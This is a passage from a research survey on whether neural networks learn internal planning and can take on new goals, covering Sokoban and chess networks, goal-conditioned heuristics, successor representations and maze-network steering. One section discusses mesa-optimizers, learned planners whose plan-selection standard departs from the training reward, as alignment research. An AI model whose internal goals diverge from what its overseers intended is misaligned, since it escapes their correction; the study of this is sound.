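Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of another DRC network and found they could read its plans without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, with 32 in each layer. In 59 of them, which the researchers call *path channels*, a strong activation on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

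The researchers then erased what some channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

The network builds its paths from both ends. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 6, so the box has to move right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In simplified form, the "box right" channel first becomes active at column 2, where the box is, and at column 5, from which one more push reaches the target. The activation then spreads forward to column 3 and backward to column 4, which completes the path. It spreads through *plan extension kernels*, small grids of weights that update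 each square from its neighbours. Because these kernels encode where a push in each direction leaves a box, they amount to part of a transition model.

The network can also abandon a path. In one 20-by-20 level, the path growing back from the target reaches a fork. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so the path continues straight, turns at a wall and runs into another wall, which produces a negative activation. The kernels that extended the path carry this negative value back along it. The path fades back to the fork, and the other branch grows until it connects with the box. Forcing the activations at the wall to be positive made the network plan a route through the wall. In a wider test on 512 levels, the same change stopped the backtracking in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values have other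 uses.

If two complete paths compete for one box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains active.

This account also helped the researchers get the network to work on a larger board. The network had trained only on small boards, and it failed on a 40-by-40 version of the level with the fork because its activations faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by a constant let it solve the level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably right. The researchers also replaced the network's final stage, which works only on boards of the original size, with a small probe that reads the next action. A procedure that repeats the same local step might well work on a much larger board after one such adjustment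 to the weights, but a set of memorized positions probably would not.

### A learned optimizer

Training is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that earn more reward. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues discussed whether training might produce a second optimizer, a network that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. The concern is that it might choose its plans by a standard other than the reward.

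Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC network is a real and harmless example of this kind of difference. The reward drops by 0.1 for every step, which favours short solutions, but the network's path channels don't represent the length of a path. The network usually picks the shorter route because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one tends to connect first. To test the effect of length separately from which path connects first, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer path. When the long path had three squares missing and the short one had two, it chose the short path.

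In ordinary levels, choosing the shortest path and choosing the first path to connect nearly always produce the same plan, so training did little to favor one rule over the other. The experiment required writing a plan into the network's memory, and the network wasted only a few steps as a result. Still, it clearly shows a learned planner whose standard for choosing plans agrees with the reward in normal conditions but departs from it in unusual ones.

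Whether the network counts as an "optimizer" depends on how strictly one defines the word. It compares routes and drops bad ones, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another. They also report that a slight change to an obstacle can alter its choice of plan for no apparent reason, which they attribute to heuristics they don't yet understand. So even the best-studied example combines planning with pattern rules.

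### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is harder to study, because the opponent also moves and the networks are larger. Leela's policy network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It learned largely by predicting which moves an AlphaZero-style search would visit. This trained it to imitate the results of look-ahead, but it never received the search's intermediate steps.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller, weaker network did not, assuming that simple rules were less likely to solve these. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

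The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the changed board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the square of the first move and the one with the altered piece, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

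One of the *attention heads* in Leela's network seems to pass this information from the later move to the earlier one. The network has 360 of these heads, which move information between squares. In this one, L12H12, a single number controls how much information passes from the later landing square to the first one. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, although the network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. A simple probe could also predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

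This is good evidence that future moves affect the network's choice in some positions, but weaker evidence of search. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and their selection of puzzles favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% in the original collection, and the effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. The squares of the opponent's replies also had no comparable effect. They suggest that the replies may have been obvious in these puzzles. But the opponent's options are half of the calculation in minimax, so this is a significant gap in the analogy with search.

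Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Counting both players' moves, some effects reached the fifth move and weak ones reached the seventh, where a probe's accuracy was low but still better than on an untrained network. The attention head L12H12 also carried information back from these later moves, mostly when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another head was more active when it didn't.

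Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, between which the network was about evenly split. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as one would expect if the network compared the two lines. But Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned a pattern several moves long, including the rook's landing square, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook. Probes and patching would then give much the same results. The reuse of one head at different distances favours a more general mechanism, but a strong test would need positions unlike those in training. Cruz suggests trying chess with slightly different rules.

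### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

Even if the network does look ahead, its final move may not follow from that lookahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each layer of Leela's network into the part that chooses a move, leaving out what the remaining layers would have added. This gave them a policy for each layer. In a tournament between these policies, playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last and 2268 for the full network.

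On a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, the full network solved 88.6%. Some of those it missed were "forgotten" puzzles, which an earlier layer had solved before later layers changed the answer. Sacrifices occurred in 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues then used Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria to build larger sets of 23,601 solved and 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the forgotten set, 87.3% involved a sacrifice and 45.6% ended in checkmate. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

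The look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions. The landing square of the player's next move still had an unusually large effect, L12H12 still passed information back from it, and probes could identify the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose, so a program that compared just those two positions would nearly always have picked the correct move.

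Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure such preferences they borrowed terms from the handcrafted evaluation in Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats, and calculated how much each layer's policy would change a term on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

- $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$'s policy gives to move $m$.
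- $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the term after that move, in hundredths of a pawn.

If a layer gives 80% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 and 20% to one that reduces it by 50, the layer's king-safety score is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6. Early and middle layers leaned toward attack, and the late layers shifted toward safety.

The researchers then *steered* the network, by adding a fixed direction to its activations, so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering in the second-to-last layer recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. This supports the idea that caution overrides the solution, but steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover hidden answers. Puzzles often reward bold moves,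 so some of the recoveries may be due more to general boldness than to a suppressed calculation.

The training objective did not favor the safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Such positions were probably very rare or absent in training, and a preference for safe moves that works in ordinary games carried over to them. In a programmed search, people decide how the results of look-ahead determine the move. A trained network has no such fixed rule, so its look-ahead and learned preferences can favor different moves, and finding one of them isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

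*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) further trained a stronger network from the Leela project by self-play without search. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves, while playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles gained the most on puzzles but lost about 260 Elo in play, so caution is not simply a defect to remove. The solution was the original network's second choice in 71% of its failures, which is consistent with good moves being narrowly outranked.

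Ratings for such networks need careful interpretation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls its network "grandmaster-level" in the title, but Miłosz and colleagues avoid that label for the same network because nobody has tested these networks in slow games against people. They point to another chess network that plays without tree search, which was rated 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess and 2299 in a tournament against engines.

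### Search around a language model and inside its text

A language model can write down its intermediate steps, so it has a way to search that Leela's network lacks. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of searching with a language model. In *external search*, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model to predict the next position, list the legal moves and evaluate them. In *internal search*, the model writes a search tree as text and then names its move, all in a single reply.

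Their model has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but it trained only on written records of board games and can't hold a conversation. It learned the rules well enough to replace a game engine. Even on random chess positions that would never arise in normal play, it predicted the board after a move correctly 99.6% of the time. External search made it considerably stronger:

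| Chess player | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2923 |
| Model with 100 simulations per move | 2988 |
| Model with 500 simulations | 3131 |
| Model with 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish, level 20, two seconds per move | 3474 |

The figures come from matches against Stockfish at several strengths, with its fast-chess ratings as the reference. Schultz and colleagues warn that the estimates for the model with search are not accurate, because that model would be too slow to play fast chess. The 286-point gain from adding search is more informative than the absolute ratings.

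For internal search, the researchers used an engine to help build trees of good moves and replies, wrote the trees out as text, and trained the model to continue such texts. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. In a test on 5,980 positions, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree. In one example, it first rated a losing move highest, but switched to the only winning move after writing out the likely replies to three candidate moves.

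External search is programmed search that uses a learned evaluation and transition model, much like MuZero's. In internal search, the network carries out the search itself, but people designed the procedure and supplied worked examples of it. Internal search therefore shows that a model can learn to search from demonstrations. The Sokoban network is better evidence that training can produce a planning method that nobody demonstrated.

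People can read written reasoning steps, but some newer models do part of their reasoning in hidden steps, feeding their activations back in as input instead of words. Researchers often assume that these hidden steps work like a scratchpad. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested this assumption on a 14-billion-parameter language model trained to play chess. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words. Replacing the hidden steps with random noise, or with the same fixed numbers for every position, did not measurably change how often its moves were legal. Removing them lowered the share slightly, and only setting them to exactly zero lowered it sharply, to 9%. The improvement therefore seems to be in the weights and not in anything the model works out as it goes. But this model still made illegal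 moves 39% of the time, and its choice of moves hardly improved. A model that plays so poorly may have no useful plan to store, so the result is weak evidence about hidden reasoning in stronger models.

### How general is learned planning?

The best evidence for internal planning comes from a network whose memory is laid out like the board it plays on, which makes it easy to store a path as a chain of squares and extend it with local steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. They caution that other designs may learn something different. Bush and colleagues saw signs of planning in a Sokoban network of another type and in a network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

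These networks also learn the rules of the game. A programmer can give a search program new rules by replacing its transition model, whereas in the Sokoban network, the weights that extend its plans encode the fact that a push moves a box one square. A game with different pushes would therefore probably need new weights. The network adapted to extra boxes and to walls that appeared partway through a level, but those changes did not alter the rules for pushing.

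There is even less evidence of planning in general-purpose language models. Taufeeque and colleagues cite work that found models preparing later words in advance when writing poetry and planning ahead in simple block-stacking tasks. They consider it an open question whether today's AI agents, which appear to reason, optimize any goal internally.

The successful interventions also did not change the networks' goals. Bush and colleagues could make a network push a box along a longer route, but the box still ended up on a target. Sandmann and colleagues changed how cautiously a chess network played, but not what counted as winning. Other researchers have changed the location a maze-solving network heads for by editing its activations, which comes closer to giving a trained network a new goal.

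## Which planners can take on a new goal without retraining?

The simplest change that gives a chess engine the goal of losing is to reverse its terminal scores, so that being checkmated counts as +1 and giving checkmate counts as −1. The search code still works but, as with Shannon's program, the old evaluation makes the engine play to win pieces until the search can reach the end of the game.

Reversing the sign of the evaluation as well doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a position has two legal moves, one that gives checkmate and one that forces the opponent to give checkmate. The position is worth +1 both to an engine whose goal is to win and to one whose goal is to lose, because each can choose the move that achieves its goal. Reversing the sign of the old value would give the second engine −1, the worst possible score.

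The reversed evaluation can also assign pieces the wrong value. In a type of chess problem called a *selfmate*, White has to force Black to give checkmate while Black tries to avoid it, and White usually needs strong pieces to do so. A planner using the reversed evaluation would give those pieces away, which would make sense only against an opponent who wants to win.

These errors arise because a value function predicts how much reward an agent will get by following a particular policy. An agent with a new goal needs a new policy, and the old values don't measure how well that policy would do. If every reward changed sign, for example, changing the sign of every value would give the correct values for the old policy, but not for the new one. AlphaZero's value network learned to predict the results of games in which both sides were trying to win. To use it for a different goal, its developers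 would have to train it again on games played for that goal.

### Working out a heuristic from the stated goal

A planner can avoid this problem by computing a new heuristic from each goal it receives. One common method is *delete relaxation*. In classical planning, each action has three lists of facts: those that must be true beforehand, those it makes true and those it makes false. Delete relaxation ignores the last list, so once a fact is true, it stays true.

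Suppose places A, B and C lie along a road in that order, with a van at A and a parcel at B. The van can drive to a neighbouring place, load the parcel or unload it. To get the parcel to A, the van has to drive to B, load, drive back and unload, which takes four actions. In the relaxed problem, the van still counts as being at A after it drives to B, so it can load the parcel at B and unload it at A without driving back, which takes three actions.

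| Goal | Shortest real plan | Shortest relaxed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel at C | 4 actions | 4 actions |
| Parcel at A | 4 actions | 3 actions |
| Parcel at C and van at A | 6 actions | 4 actions |

Every real plan also works in the relaxed problem, so the shortest relaxed plan can't be longer than the shortest real one. Its length is therefore an admissible estimate. But finding the shortest relaxed plan can take too long in a large problem, so the FF heuristic uses one that is quick to build but may not be the shortest, and its estimate isn't guaranteed to be admissible.

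This is a fixed heuristic, like Shannon's piece values, but it works for any goal that the planning language can express.

### Learned heuristics with a place for the goal

Learned heuristics also differ in whether they can take on a new goal without retraining. Agostinelli's *Opportunities and Challenges for Domain-Independent Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two that use similar methods. DeepCubeA learns to estimate how many moves a puzzle is from being solved. It trains on examples generated by starting at the solved puzzle and making moves in reverse. Training takes about a million steps, with 5,000 states in each. The network receives only the current state as input, so a new goal requires retraining.

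DeepCubeAg's heuristic is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it takes the goal as a second input. To create a training example, the program starts from some state, makes random moves and keeps a random part of the final state as the goal. On a Rubik's Cube, this might be the colours of eleven particular stickers. The goal is always reachable because the random moves reached it. The network learns to estimate the distance from any state to the nearest state that matches the goal.

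Agostinelli also tested Fast Downward, a planner that computes heuristics such as FF from a formal description of the problem. Each planner had 200 seconds per task. The table shows the share of tasks solved for each puzzle's usual goal and for randomly chosen goals.

| Puzzle | Goal | DeepCubeA | DeepCubeAg | Fast Downward with FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | Usual | 100% | 100% | 0% |
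| Rubik's Cube | Random | Needs retraining | 99.4% | 31.2% |
| 15-puzzle | Usual | 100% | 100% | 80.8% |
| 15-puzzle | Random | Needs retraining | 100% | 89.2% |
| 24-puzzle | Usual | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 24-puzzle | Random | Needs retraining | 99.6% | 26.0% |

The random goals were easier on average because some specified very little of the final state. This probably explains why Fast Downward did better on them. Both planners could handle new goals without retraining, but DeepCubeAg was more effective because Fast Downward was often too slow.

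DeepCubeAg is more flexible than DeepCubeA, but it found shortest solutions less often on some puzzles. On the Rubik's Cube with the usual goal, DeepCubeA found a shortest solution 60.3% of the time and DeepCubeAg 35.0%. On the 24-puzzle, the rates were 97.0% and 55.2%, though DeepCubeAg did slightly better on the 15-puzzle.

Users can also describe a goal for DeepCubeAg in a few lines of logic, which a separate program turns into specific patterns of stickers. One goal was a cross on each face of the cube, in the colour of that face's centre. The heuristic was trained without information about which goals users would later describe. Solutions for the crosses averaged about 13 moves, compared with 24 for a fully solved cube. A solved cube also has the six crosses, so the shorter solutions mean the heuristic was guiding the search to a nearer state that met the description.

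In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained heuristics that also work when the number of objects changes. Their network represents a planning problem as objects and relations, such as "block 3 is on block 2", and takes as input the facts that are true now and the facts the goal requires. It applies the same learned functions to each relation, however many there are. During training, a programmed search guided by the network tries to solve problems, and its results are used to improve the network.

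In Blocksworld, the training problems had at most 29 blocks and the test problems had up to 488. The trained network solved all 90 test problems by taking the action it rated highest at each step. LAMA, a standard planner that computes its heuristics from the stated goal, solved 61% of them. LAMA did better in two other domains, solving every satellite problem and 79% of the planetary rover problems, while the network solved 61% and 24%. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the network's weaker results there to a known limit on which situations such networks can distinguish.

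A programmed search guided by the same network solved 79% of the Blocksworld problems instead of 100%. According to Aichmüller and colleagues, the network remained good at ranking the actions available in one state, but its scores for different states became less comparable as the problems grew. This affects a search more because it has to compare many different states.

The network also can't accept some goals at all. Each domain needed its own trained network, which works only with that domain's relations. Five harder levels of a box-pushing game had to be left out of the tests because their descriptions used a relation that had not appeared in training. A goal-conditioned heuristic can therefore take on a new goal only if it's described with relations the heuristic learned in training.

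### Swapping the rewards or the roads

Both learned puzzle heuristics need retraining if the rules of the puzzle change. Some systems can cope with a change of goal or a change of rules, but not both. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) describes a small test that separates the two kinds of change.

An agent first learns that the path through states 1, 3 and 5 ends with $10 and the path through 2, 4 and 6 ends with $1, so it should prefer to start at 1. Then either the rewards or the transitions change, and the agent can explore the change only from the middle states, 3 and 4. In *reward revaluation*, the rewards at 5 and 6 are swapped. In *transition revaluation*, the rewards stay the same, but 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. Either way, the agent should now prefer to start at 2. The test is whether it changes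 its preference without travelling from 1 or 2 again.

The result depends on what the agent has stored. An agent with *cached values* stores only the total reward it expects from each state. When it sees the change, it corrects its values for 3 and 4. Its value for state 1 stays at 10, because the usual update rule corrects that value only when the agent next moves from 1 to 3. In general, a local change in the world requires only a local change in a model of it, but it can affect the cached values of distant states (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive representations*).

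The *successor representation* splits a value into two parts:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

- $M(s,s')$ is the number of times the agent expects to be in state $s'$ if it starts at $s$ and follows its present policy, with later visits discounted.
- $R(s')$ is the reward in state $s'$.

With no discounting, the row of $M$ for state 1 has a 1 for states 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 elsewhere. At first $R$ is 10 at state 5 and 1 at state 6, so $V(1) = 10$ and $V(2) = 1$. After the rewards swap, the agent learns that $R(5) = 1$ and $R(6) = 10$. The formula immediately gives the correct values, $V(1) = 1$ and $V(2) = 10$.

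After the roads cross over, the agent corrects the rows of $M$ for states 3 and 4. But the row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5, so $V(1)$ stays at 10. The matrix records how often each state will follow but not the individual steps, so the agent can't replace one step and work out the rest.

A full model stores each step and each reward separately. A planner can use it to follow the new route from 1 to 3 to 6 and find the $1 at the end.

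| What the agent stores | Values of states 1 and 2 after the rewards swap | Values of states 1 and 2 after the roads cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Full model | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

Psychologists similarly distinguish habits, which a stimulus triggers, from goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowledge of consequences. The essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* suggests that cached values correspond to habits and full models to goal-directed behaviour. A commenter replied that systems without a model, such as AlphaZero without its tree search, still seem fairly goal-directed. Both can be right if pursuing a goal and switching goals are different abilities, because an agent with cached values can be very capable at pursuing one goal but unable to switch to another.

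### How people do on the test

In 2017, 58 people each played twenty short games based on this test, with pictures as the states. They changed their preference most after the rewards swapped, less after the roads crossed, and least in control games where nothing changed, so they adapted at least partly to both changes. None of the three kinds of agent shows this pattern alone. The researchers proposed that people combine a successor representation with a full model. People also took longer to answer after the roads crossed, which would make sense if they were using the full model, the slower method, more often.

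Geerts and colleagues explain the partial success differently. Their version of the successor representation also tracks how its predictions vary together. During learning, the predictions for states 1 and 3 rise together. When the agent then sees state 3 lead to state 6, it also partly corrects its prediction for state 1, without a full model.

A simpler explanation is that people have a full model but learn about rewards faster than about which states lead to which. A second experiment in 2017 tested this with *policy revaluation*, in which a new reward changes which action is best at an intermediate state. Suppose a player can enter a left room, whose two doors lead to $0 and $15, or a right room, whose two doors lead to $0 and $30. The player learns to go right. The player then starts in the left room and finds that the $0 door now leads to $45.

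Only a reward has changed, so a full model that learns rewards quickly should adapt easily, but a successor representation should not. Under the player's old policy, a visit to the left room always ended at the $15 door, so the matrix predicts no visits to the $45 door. The room's value is 0 × 45 + 1 × 15 = 15, still less than 30. In the experiment, people adapted to policy changes about as poorly as to changed roads, and clearly worse than to ordinary reward changes. This result favoured the successor representation.

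A larger experiment gave a different result for policy revaluation. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people on a longer task with ten states. One group of 130 low-risk drinkers looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment. They again adapted much better to changed rewards than to changed routes, and after the routes changed they switched no more often than in the control condition. But they handled policy revaluation and reward revaluation equally well.

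A full model that learns rewards faster than roads could produce this pattern, though the 2017 experiment seemed to rule that explanation out. Musial and colleagues found that a successor representation could also produce it if the agent built its matrix by assuming random choices instead of its own policy. In the two-room example, each door then has a weight of one half. After the change, the left room is worth (45 + 15) / 2 = 30 and the right room is worth (0 + 30) / 2 = 15, so the player correctly goes left. A version of this random-choice account fitted people's choices somewhat better, but Musial and colleagues had not planned to test it and say their data can't clearly separate the two explanations.

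The response times also conflict with the earlier ones, since people in this group answered faster after the roads changed than after the rewards did. In both experiments, people adapted more easily to a new reward than to a new road, but how they do it remains uncertain. The setting also seems to matter. People who did the task by collecting drinks in a virtual bar seemed to rely more on cached values, whether or not they were high-risk drinkers.

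### Steering a maze network

Neural networks that choose actions directly have no separate reward table to edit, but some may still represent their goal internally. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a representation in a network with 3.5 million parameters. The network had learned to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 area in the top-right corner.

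When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes separated, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. They concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

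About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of activations, or channels, and 11 of them track the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these 11 with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

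The researchers could then redirect the network by hand. When they set just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value, at a chosen spot, the network often went there instead of to the real cheese. They measured this by the average probability (a geometric mean) that the network gave to each correct step on the way to the chosen square. In small mazes with the cheese removed, this averaged 0.647 across all squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These figures are modest, because if every step had a probability of 0.695, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, though it could also recover from a mistake.

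Squares near the usual route to the top-right corner were the easiest targets. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find. Among other edits, subtracting the difference that the cheese made to the activations weakened the network's tendency to go to the cheese, but adding the difference did not strengthen it.

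These edits gave the network a new destination without retraining, which is a form of goal flexibility. But each new goal was a place in the maze. The experiment provides no evidence that a similar edit could make the network avoid the cheese for as long as possible or visit every dead end, and the network may have no representation of such goals.

### Does training favour search that accepts any goal?

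Some alignment researchers predict that training more capable networks will produce *general-purpose search*, a process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it. Such a process would be *retargetable*, meaning that a person who found where it takes in its goal could replace that goal with another.

Their argument starts from how search divides up a problem. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a person might first look for a route to Sacramento, which is a smaller search problem. A procedure that works only for Seattle can't solve it, so even a system with a single final goal has a use for retargetable search, which accepts any destination. This seems right, and the Sokoban network's plan channels, which connect boxes to targets wherever they lie, are a simple example. But the smaller goals on a drive are all places, and a system that switches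 easily among destinations could still have no way to take on another kind of goal.

If every goal needed its own heuristics, general-purpose search would be hopelessly slow on anything new. One answer is that a system can generate heuristics by relaxing the problem, as delete relaxation does. Another is that many heuristics depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal. For example, a person short of time can start by looking for a gap in the calendar, whether the plan is to buy groceries, hold a meeting or take a holiday.

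The evidence is mixed. Relaxation gives Fast Downward a heuristic for every goal on the Rubik's Cube, but the heuristic is too weak to solve the standard puzzle in the time allowed. In chess, a queen's value partly carries over to a different goal. It helps a player to win and also to force a selfmate, in which an unwilling opponent has to checkmate the player. But a queen is a liability for a player who wants to lose to an opponent who is trying to win.

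The final step of the argument is that training will favour a few general parts, such as a retargetable search, over a large collection of special ones. If a method needs few of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value without disturbing it. Many different parameter settings then implement the method, so training is more likely to find it. When the training tasks vary widely, the network also needs a method that works for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2019 for expecting mesa-optimizers.

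Whether a network can take on a new goal without retraining depends heavily on what varied in its training. The maze network trained on 100,000 mazes, but the cheese was always in the same corner, so it handled new layouts much more reliably than new cheese positions. DeepCubeAg trained on a different goal in each example and could then accept almost any pattern of stickers as a goal.

A network may also learn to handle new goals without searching. Aichmüller and colleagues' network does this in Blocksworld by ranking the available actions, and it solves problems with hundreds of blocks without a programmed search. Blocksworld has simple rules that work for every goal, so a compact network can learn them directly. Sokoban probably has no such rules. On 1,000 Sokoban puzzles, the same kind of network solved 681 by ranking actions alone and all 1,000 when it guided a search. The case for general-purpose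 search is strongest for tasks that are varied and have no simple solution.

### Planning as a set of learned habits

Supporters of this view often point to people, who can take on almost any job and work out how to do it. Schmied's essay *Social agency*, written in 2023 and published in 2026, disputes that description, arguing that human long-term planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people learn from each other. The usual assumption is that reflexes develop into heuristics, and heuristics into a general planning ability.

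Schmied gives the example of students who start looking at colleges near the end of high school. They appear to be planning for the long term, but many do it because other people their age do. Schmied also argues that it would be very hard for the brain to learn long-term planning from results. If someone orders a cake and it arrives a week later, the reward comes too late to strengthen the decision to order it. Copying the habit of ordering ahead is much easier. Schmied claims that over thousands of years people copied those who were successful, so the habits that spread tended to achieve goals.

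If this is right, human flexibility is weaker evidence for general-purpose search, because people could take on a new goal mainly when they already had a suitable habit for it. Schmied adds that language models now pursue coherent goals in complicated coding tasks by imitating human planning, and that further training reinforces the patterns that work. On this account, the models did not need to develop a simple, general planning method.

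The essay relies mostly on introspection, and Schmied admits to knowing little about the relevant fields. Schmied also allows that people build "some version" of general planning out of these habits. One reader replied that a smaller and simpler general core must remain, including habits such as checking one's own reasoning, which help with many goals. The reader added that a person locked in a room with a deck of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game without anyone to copy. Schmied agreed but said this kind of learning works only when feedback comes quickly.

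How people acquire a planning habit doesn't determine how many goals it can serve. A child may learn from a teacher to solve problems step by step, a habit that applies to nearly any problem, while a habit such as applying to college serves only a few goals. The social account is therefore evidence against retargetable planning only to the extent that most human planning habits are narrow, and the essay gives too few examples to show that.

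The revaluation experiments offer some evidence for a general core. People changed their choices when the rewards moved, even though they had first seen the rooms a few minutes earlier and had no custom to follow. But those tasks were only a few steps long and gave feedback within seconds, and Schmied concedes such cases. The disagreement is about plans that take months or years, and neither Schmied nor the readers who replied cite an experiment on goals that long.

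## How does an agent decide what to think about?

A planner that can take on a new goal still has limited time, so it has to decide which sequences of actions to examine and when to stop and act. A simple program follows a rule fixed in advance, such as searching every sequence to the same depth. *Rational metareasoning* treats each computation as an action that takes time. A computation is worth doing if it improves the agent's eventual choice enough to justify that time.

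*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of choosing which computations to run to 1968, when Matheson applied the economics of information to computation and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose their computations as well as possible before acting. Around 1990, Russell and Wefald described the choice of computations as a sequence of decisions and used this approach to control a program that played Othello.

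### The value of a computation

Suppose an agent has to choose between two moves. Move A is worth 0.6 for certain. Move B is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1, so its expected value is 0.5. If the agent doesn't think any further, it should choose A.

Now suppose the agent can work out exactly what B is worth. There is a 60% chance that B is worth less than 0.6, in which case the agent still chooses A. There is a 40% chance that B is worth more, in which case the agent chooses B, whose average value is then 0.8. The expected result is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is 0.08 better than before. Working out B's value is therefore worthwhile if the effort reduces the result by less than 0.08.

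Thinking about a question helps an agent choose only if the answer could change its choice. If A were worth 0.95, the agent would know just as little about B, but learning B's value would improve the expected result by only about 0.001.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all this thinking. They describe the whole process as a *metalevel decision process*, a Markov decision process in which the agent acts on its own beliefs:

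- The states are the agent's beliefs about how good each move is.
- The actions are the available computations, plus the option to stop thinking and make a move.
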